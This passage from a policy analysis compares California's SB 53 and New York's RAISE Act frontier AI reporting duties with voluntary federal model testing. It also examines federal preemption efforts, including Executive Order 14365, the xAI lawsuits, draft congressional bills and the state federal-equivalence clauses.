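| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in New York, for large developers | None in the June order |
| Do federal officials find out? | Only if someone passes the report on | Yes |

The federal arrangements clearly provide more detail than the state reports. A tester with access to a model can try an attack its developer never thought of, whereas a state official has only the developer's description. Federal agencies can also handle classified information. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. That may be unfair to CAISI, but it is plausible for code-breaking.

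Coverage is more mixed. State law applies even to companies that do not want to deal with the government, and the summaries can include biological risks that the June order's benchmarks do not cover. The summaries can also arrive earlier. If a developer assessed a model and put it into wide internal use on 10 January 2027, a quarterly summary would be due on 31 March. If the developer then released the model to trusted partners on 1 May, the 30-day federal preview would start no earlier than 1 April. But the cryptography case shows that a company can volunteer information on subjects that neither the state laws nor the federal benchmarks cover.

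The harder disagreement is about whether cooperation is reliable. The White House presents it as an alternative to "overly burdensome regulation", and supporters can point out that at least three competing companies disclosed a very sensitive discovery without a law requiring it. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the episode "smart, proactive thinking". Companies may talk more freely to an agency that is trying to help them than to one that can pass what they say to a prosecutor.

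California's legislature took the opposite view when it passed SB 53. It found that the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, and concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The cryptography disclosures do not refute this. The public knows about them because the companies came forward, and would probably not know about a company that had found the same weaknesses and kept quiet. The public also cannot check the claim that the companies reported "promptly", because Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exact discovery dates.

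After the companies came forward, according to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this line of research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He names no sources for this, and the June order does not authorize mandatory approval. If he is right, federal access is less voluntary than it looks, which makes it more dependable for now. But a company would also have a reason to delay telling officials about a capability that might lead them to hold up its next product. A reporting duty with a deadline would not remove that reason, but it would make delaying past the deadline illegal.

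Federal access also depends heavily on who is president. Trump ended mandatory reporting to the Commerce Department by signing an order, and a successor could end the present arrangements just as easily. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders might not notice if companies stopped taking part. A state legislature has to vote in public to repeal a reporting law, although Congress could override that law.

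State incident reports and CAISI's tests could make each other more useful. A CAISI tester who had spent two weeks with a model might learn far more from a three-sentence incident report about it than Cal OES would. State reports could also alert CAISI to failures that appeared only after its tests. Cal OES and the DFS office already have the legal power to send incident reports to CAISI, so neither needs new legislation to begin.

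## Federal preemption of the state reporting laws

Cal OES and the DFS office can send reports to federal agencies only while the laws requiring those reports remain in force. President Trump has tried since December 2025 to weaken state AI laws through an executive order, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override many of them. As of early December 2026, neither effort had ended any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

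### Why an executive order is not enough

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, treaties and the laws Congress passes above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and cannot by itself override a state law. A president could issue binding rules on reporting by AI developers if Congress had granted that power, but it has not. Agency regulations likewise override state law only if Congress authorized the agency to regulate the matter.

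Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal rules leave no room for state ones. Courts have little basis for inferring preemption of state frontier AI reporting laws, because Congress has passed no reporting statute and federal testing is voluntary. A developer can give CAISI a model to test and still report incidents to Cal OES.

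Classified information is a narrow exception. If a developer's risk assessment relied on the government's classified hacking benchmarks, federal secrecy law could stop the developer from sending those details to a state office, even if SB 53 required it. The developer would still have to send a summary of the assessment, because it could leave the classified details out.

### Executive Order 14365 and its results

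Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 conflicting state ones. Until Congress enacts such a standard, the order directs agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
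|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; the department has since backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no clear sign of a list since |
| Broadband funding condition | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; guidance still missing on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July |
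| Federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list to open a proceeding | No clear sign of a proceeding |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Four pages, published in March |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, it can argue that these laws regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, or make any other argument the attorney general finds convincing. No task force lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have become public.

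The Commerce Department's list would identify laws for the task force to challenge and states that might lose money, and it would start the timetable for the federal reporting standard. It would not itself change any state law. The order requires the list to include laws that compel developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. Commerce could put SB 53 in that category only if it concluded that the law is unconstitutional. But the department could also list a reporting law simply because it considered the law onerous and contrary to the president's policy.

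Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy asked Commerce on 19 February to list Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act in its evaluation of state AI laws, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. New York was still rewriting its law, so the version then on the books was stricter than the one that takes effect in January. Commerce had not published the evaluation as of 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Much of the order cannot be applied without the list.

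### The threat to states' funding

The order tries to withhold money from states under the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42 billion fund for internet connections that Congress created in 2021. States with laws on the Commerce list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, which can be spent on things other than building networks. About $21 billion remained after the first round of state proposals.

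The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, has repeatedly delayed its guidance. In March it announced that it needed more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised the guidance "this summer". On 3 September the agency instead opened another round of network construction and left other uses for later, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators, two of them Republicans, were still asking for the guidance on 30 September.

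If the condition appears, states will have a good argument against it. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to state the conditions on a grant clearly, so that a state knows what it is accepting. Congress set up this program to pay for broadband and did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

A less prominent provision could do more damage to state reporting by telling every agency to consider whether it can attach a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. If California signed one covering SB 53, developers would still be legally required to report, but the attorney general could not penalize them for failing to do so. Outsiders might see little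 change because the reports are confidential.

### The proposed federal reporting standard

Section 6 of the order deals most directly with the subject of the state laws. It tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. His deadline for opening it is 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, so Commerce's delay has postponed that date too.

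FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told members of Congress that the commission would start the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general had opposed an earlier FCC inquiry into preemption, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

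The FCC's authority to preempt the state laws is doubtful. Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, such as telephone service and broadcasting. Training a model is hardly a form of communication, even though developers send the model's answers over the internet. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to block all state net neutrality rules, because the commission had given up the authority it needed to regulate the same subject itself. A court could apply that reasoning to AI.

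The FCC would also be an odd place to send these reports, because it has engineers who understand networks but no established role in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A federal standard that replaced reporting to Cal OES with reporting to the FCC would give federal officials new information only if the FCC passed the reports to CAISI or another agency that could use them.

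### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that force AI models to alter "truthful outputs". In its proposed statement, the FTC threatens action against companies that secretly distort their systems' answers, including for ideological reasons, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The FTC argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with this federal scheme. In comments on the proposal, the digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

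Even if the FTC is right, its theory does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither law requires developers to change a model's answers. Both prohibit them from making false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what the FTC already expects of companies.

The order has not stopped states from legislating. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, and Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law in July. Axios reported that the White House had called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills it disliked. Such pressure can work without a court ruling, but it is less likely to persuade the Democratic majorities in California and New York.

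### What the Colorado and Minnesota cases decided

Colorado's AI Act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", unfair treatment by AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

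xAI's lawsuit did not settle whether the Colorado AI Act was constitutional. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law before it took effect, and the judge agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that Colorado also agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. The legislature then revised the law, and in July News From The States described the ban on algorithmic discrimination as a former ban.

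xAI's next case, in Minnesota, concerned a ban on tools that generate fake nude images of people. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its signing to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm but did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

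That ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, but its reasoning could influence them. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. A developer that asked for an emergency order in late December would have waited about nine months after the signing, three times as long as xAI waited. Without an emergency order, it could still challenge the law, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

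The Colorado case is also a poor model for a challenge to reporting laws. It involved discrimination by race and sex, and a federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private equal protection lawsuits on those grounds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act present no such issue, so the Justice Department would need another basis for a suit, most likely one of two constitutional arguments that a developer could also make.

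### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that, even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Executive Order 14365 claims that state AI laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

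It would be hard to show that either state law discriminates against out-of-state developers. Both impose the same duties on local developers, and California's falls most heavily on companies based in California.

The argument about effects outside the state became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the court refused to strike down a law merely because it changed how businesses operated elsewhere. A challenger can still try to prove that the burden is clearly excessive.

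Confidential reports impose little burden because the documents can be short, and a company that meets New York's incident deadlines also meets California's. A challenger's best case would involve SB 53's lack of an express geographic limit. If a developer in Texas had an incident there with a model it had never offered in California, it could reasonably question why Cal OES should be involved. New York avoids much of this problem by covering only models with a connection to the state.

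The requirement to publish documents is slightly easier to challenge because a developer must also follow its published framework, which affects conduct as well as paperwork. If the Texas developer promised in its framework to test every model before internal use, California could penalize it for skipping a test in Texas. But the developer wrote the promise, and it can publish one framework that satisfies every state. The burden would become serious if states required incompatible safeguards, which California and New York do not currently do.

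### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts still disagree about how far this lenient test extends beyond advertising. When the test does not apply, the state may have to show that no less intrusive law would work.

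This argument is stronger against some published documents than others. A model's release date and supported languages are plainly facts. A description of how a company tests its models is also largely factual, but a statement about whether a model poses catastrophic risk involves judgment on a disputed subject. A developer that considers such risks imaginary could argue that California makes it discuss its product in the state's alarming terms.

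The most threatening precedent comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In September 2024 it held that the state probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Those reports forced companies to take positions on politically divisive questions. California could answer that biological weapons and stolen model weights differ from hate speech, and that SB 53 lets a developer conclude that its risk is low. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more willing to accept disclosure rules. For example, it upheld New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts.

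Confidentiality gives the states only limited protection against First Amendment challenges. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California violated freedom of association by requiring charities to tell the attorney general who their major donors were, although the state had promised not to publish the names. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied a similar principle to speech when it ruled against a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, but businesses still had to give their opinion on potential harm.

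Incident reports are the safest of the state channels under this argument because they describe something that has happened, as do airlines' accident reports and drug companies' side-effect reports. The internal-use summary looks more like the assessments in the children's case because the developer has to evaluate what might go wrong. But the children's law pushed businesses to judge and restrict lawful content, while SB 53 covers weapons, serious crimes and loss of control.

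The reporting duties in both laws would probably survive a challenge as a whole, but a court might well strike down part of them. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk assessments but kept the incident reports, federal officials would lose the information they can read directly and keep the information that a state has to forward to them.

### Bills that would override state laws

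Congress has far more power than the president to preempt the state reporting laws. It can regulate interstate commerce and specify which state laws a federal statute overrides, so none of the doubts about the FCC's authority would apply.

Congress has repeatedly declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans tried again that November, but Congress left the language out of the annual defense bill. Axios described the March recommendation required by Executive Order 14365 as a list of priorities for legislators. The order had required the recommendation to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, but it did not include frontier reporting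 among these exemptions.

#### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

How much of the state laws the freeze would suspend depends largely on the meaning of "development". Internal-use summaries and frameworks are mainly about how a company builds and handles its models, so they would almost certainly stop. Transparency reports and incident reports are harder to classify, because transparency reports are due when a developer releases a model and an incident can involve a customer's use of a finished product. Companies would argue that the freeze covered both. The whistleblower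 chapter of SB 53 is in the Labor Code and might survive as employment law, but it would be much less useful if SB 53's other rules were suspended, because employees would have fewer violations to report.

The draft would replace the state duties with a requirement that CAISI-licensed organizations audit leading developers twice a year. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also codify existing federal programs. It would extend a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

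Good audits would let federal officials check what a developer says, but they would reveal incidents more slowly than incident reports do. If a developer had an audit on 1 July and lost control of a model on 2 July, the next auditor might not arrive until January, whereas New York requires a report within 72 hours. Federal officials would learn of incidents promptly only if the bill also required developers to report them by a deadline.

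A gap in reporting could also open at the start of the freeze. Suppose Congress enacted a bill of this kind on 1 March 2027 and froze state laws the same day. If CAISI needed a year to license auditors and the first audits took another six months, no audit would be ready until 1 September 2028. Federal officials would have neither state reports nor audits for the first half of the three-year freeze.

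Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so the state duties should resume after three years unless Congress extended the freeze. But New York's DFS office depends on fees from registered developers, so if registration stopped in 2027, the office could lose its staff and have to start again in 2030.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

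#### The September talks in the Senate

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were in talks over federal AI legislation. Cruz had championed the failed moratorium in 2025. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Republicans could not pass preemption without Democrats like Klobuchar.

No agreed terms appear to be public, so the effect on state reporting is unknown. A deal that preempted only laws on, say, how models answer questions would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act intact. One that preempted "frontier AI" laws would end most or all of the state reporting channels and leave federal officials worse informed, unless it created a federal duty to report incidents. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy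 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a sign that conditions did not favor quick agreement.

#### The draft Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

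The draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it is not yet clear which state reporting channels would end. Evaluations would be the main source of new information and, like audits, could miss an incident that happened between evaluations.

To prove an imminent danger in court, federal lawyers would need evidence quickly, and an incident report or an employee's warning might be the only early evidence available outside the company. If the final wording ended the state incident reports without creating federal ones, the government would lose one way of learning about the emergencies it had just been given the power to act on.

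### The position after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue despite the result, but says it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Congress had not enacted preemption by early December 2026. The current Congress has until 3 January 2027 to pass the Obernolte-Trahan proposal or another preemption bill. The most plausible route in the remaining weeks is to add a short preemption clause to a large year-end defense or government funding bill. Legislators feel they have to pass such bills, so the clause could become law with little debate. Republicans tried this route in 2025. If Congress does not enact preemption before 1 January, the RAISE Act's duties will begin that day, two days before the new Congress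 begins.

From January, a preemption bill will need support from Democratic leaders, and Trump can veto a bill he thinks regulates too much, which would take two-thirds of both houses to override. Trump wants fewer state laws and many Democrats want binding federal duties, so the two sides could trade. A deal that replaced state reporting with federal reporting is more likely than outright preemption, but whether officials ended up knowing more or less would depend on how the law was written.

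### The federal equivalence clause

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each contain a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a designated federal standard. The states chose to include these clauses, so the clauses do not depend on any federal power to preempt state law.

Under California's clause, Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to SB 53's incident-reporting rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. If a developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules for as long as it does so. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

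The federal standard does not have to require developers to send any reports to California. After a designation, Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from every developer that switched to it. New York's clause also allows a federal substitute, but the developer must still send copies of its reports to the DFS office.

The difference would matter if federal officials did not act on a report. Suppose the Commerce Department adopted a 72-hour rule in 2028 and both states designated it. A developer that reported an incident on 10 March would notify Commerce and New York, but might not notify California. New York could investigate the same day, while California's attorney general would have to learn of the incident from New York, the press or an employee.

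Guidance is normally voluntary, but once a developer declared that it would follow a designated guidance document, California could penalize the developer for departing from it. CAISI could therefore help create an enforceable reporting standard without a new act of Congress, though it would first have to write the guidance. The White House's voluntary framework is unlikely to qualify because it probably does not cover incidents.

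The clause could leave a gap in reporting if a federal standard is withdrawn. Cal OES must revoke its designation of a standard that no longer meets the conditions, but doing so requires a change in regulations. If a new president withdrew the standard on his first day, as Trump did with Biden's order, a developer could argue that it owed no incident reports to anyone until Cal OES acted. The legislature could close this gap by making the state duty resume automatically when the federal standard ends.

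The clause covers only incident reports. A designated federal standard would not excuse a developer from publishing its framework, preparing transparency reports or sending internal-use summaries. Those duties would continue unless Congress or a court removed them.

### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of preemption say that different state rules waste money and slow companies down. Executive Order 14365 says that 50 different state systems are especially hard on start-ups. That may be true of state AI laws in general, but it is a weak argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require little or nothing of companies below the revenue threshold. The two laws' definitions are also similar enough that a developer can prepare most documents once for both.

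State requirements could diverge further. Illinois has added audits, New York's office can write further rules, and other states may choose different thresholds or require different tests. A developer might then spend more time reconciling forms than investigating incidents. Supporters of a single rule have reason to object before that happens.

A better argument for preemption is that a stolen model or a newly discovered way to break encryption threatens the whole country, and federal agencies have the classified information, the specialists and the power to respond abroad. A national law could require reports to go directly to those agencies, whereas nobody is obliged to forward a state report to them.

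Defenders of the state reporting laws can accept all of this, because their main point is that the national system does not exist. Biden's order produced only one confirmed survey, and under Trump there is no clear sign that the FCC has begun to consider a reporting standard. If Congress had preempted the state laws in exchange for either federal promise, it would have removed working reporting requirements and gained very little.

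States can also act when federal officials choose not to. California's attorney general, for example, used his own powers to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A federal agency might hesitate to press companies as hard if it depends on their cooperation for early access to their models. Sending reports to both state and federal officials makes it harder for one official to ignore an embarrassing report, though every extra copy adds some risk of a leak.

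The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing and the content of the federal rule. Congress could preempt the state duties one at a time, each only once a federal agency was receiving equivalent reports. The duty to send incident reports to the states would end when the federal incident deadline took effect, and the duty to send them internal-use summaries would end when a federal agency had received the first federal summaries. If a later administration stopped collecting the federal reports, the state duties would return. Companies would have to report under two systems for perhaps a year, which is a modest burden for the few that train frontier models.

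New York's requirement for copies offers an even simpler compromise. Developers could follow a single federal standard, write one report and send it to every office entitled to receive it. That would address most of the complaint about conflicting rules, because developers would only have to add a recipient to a report they already had to send.
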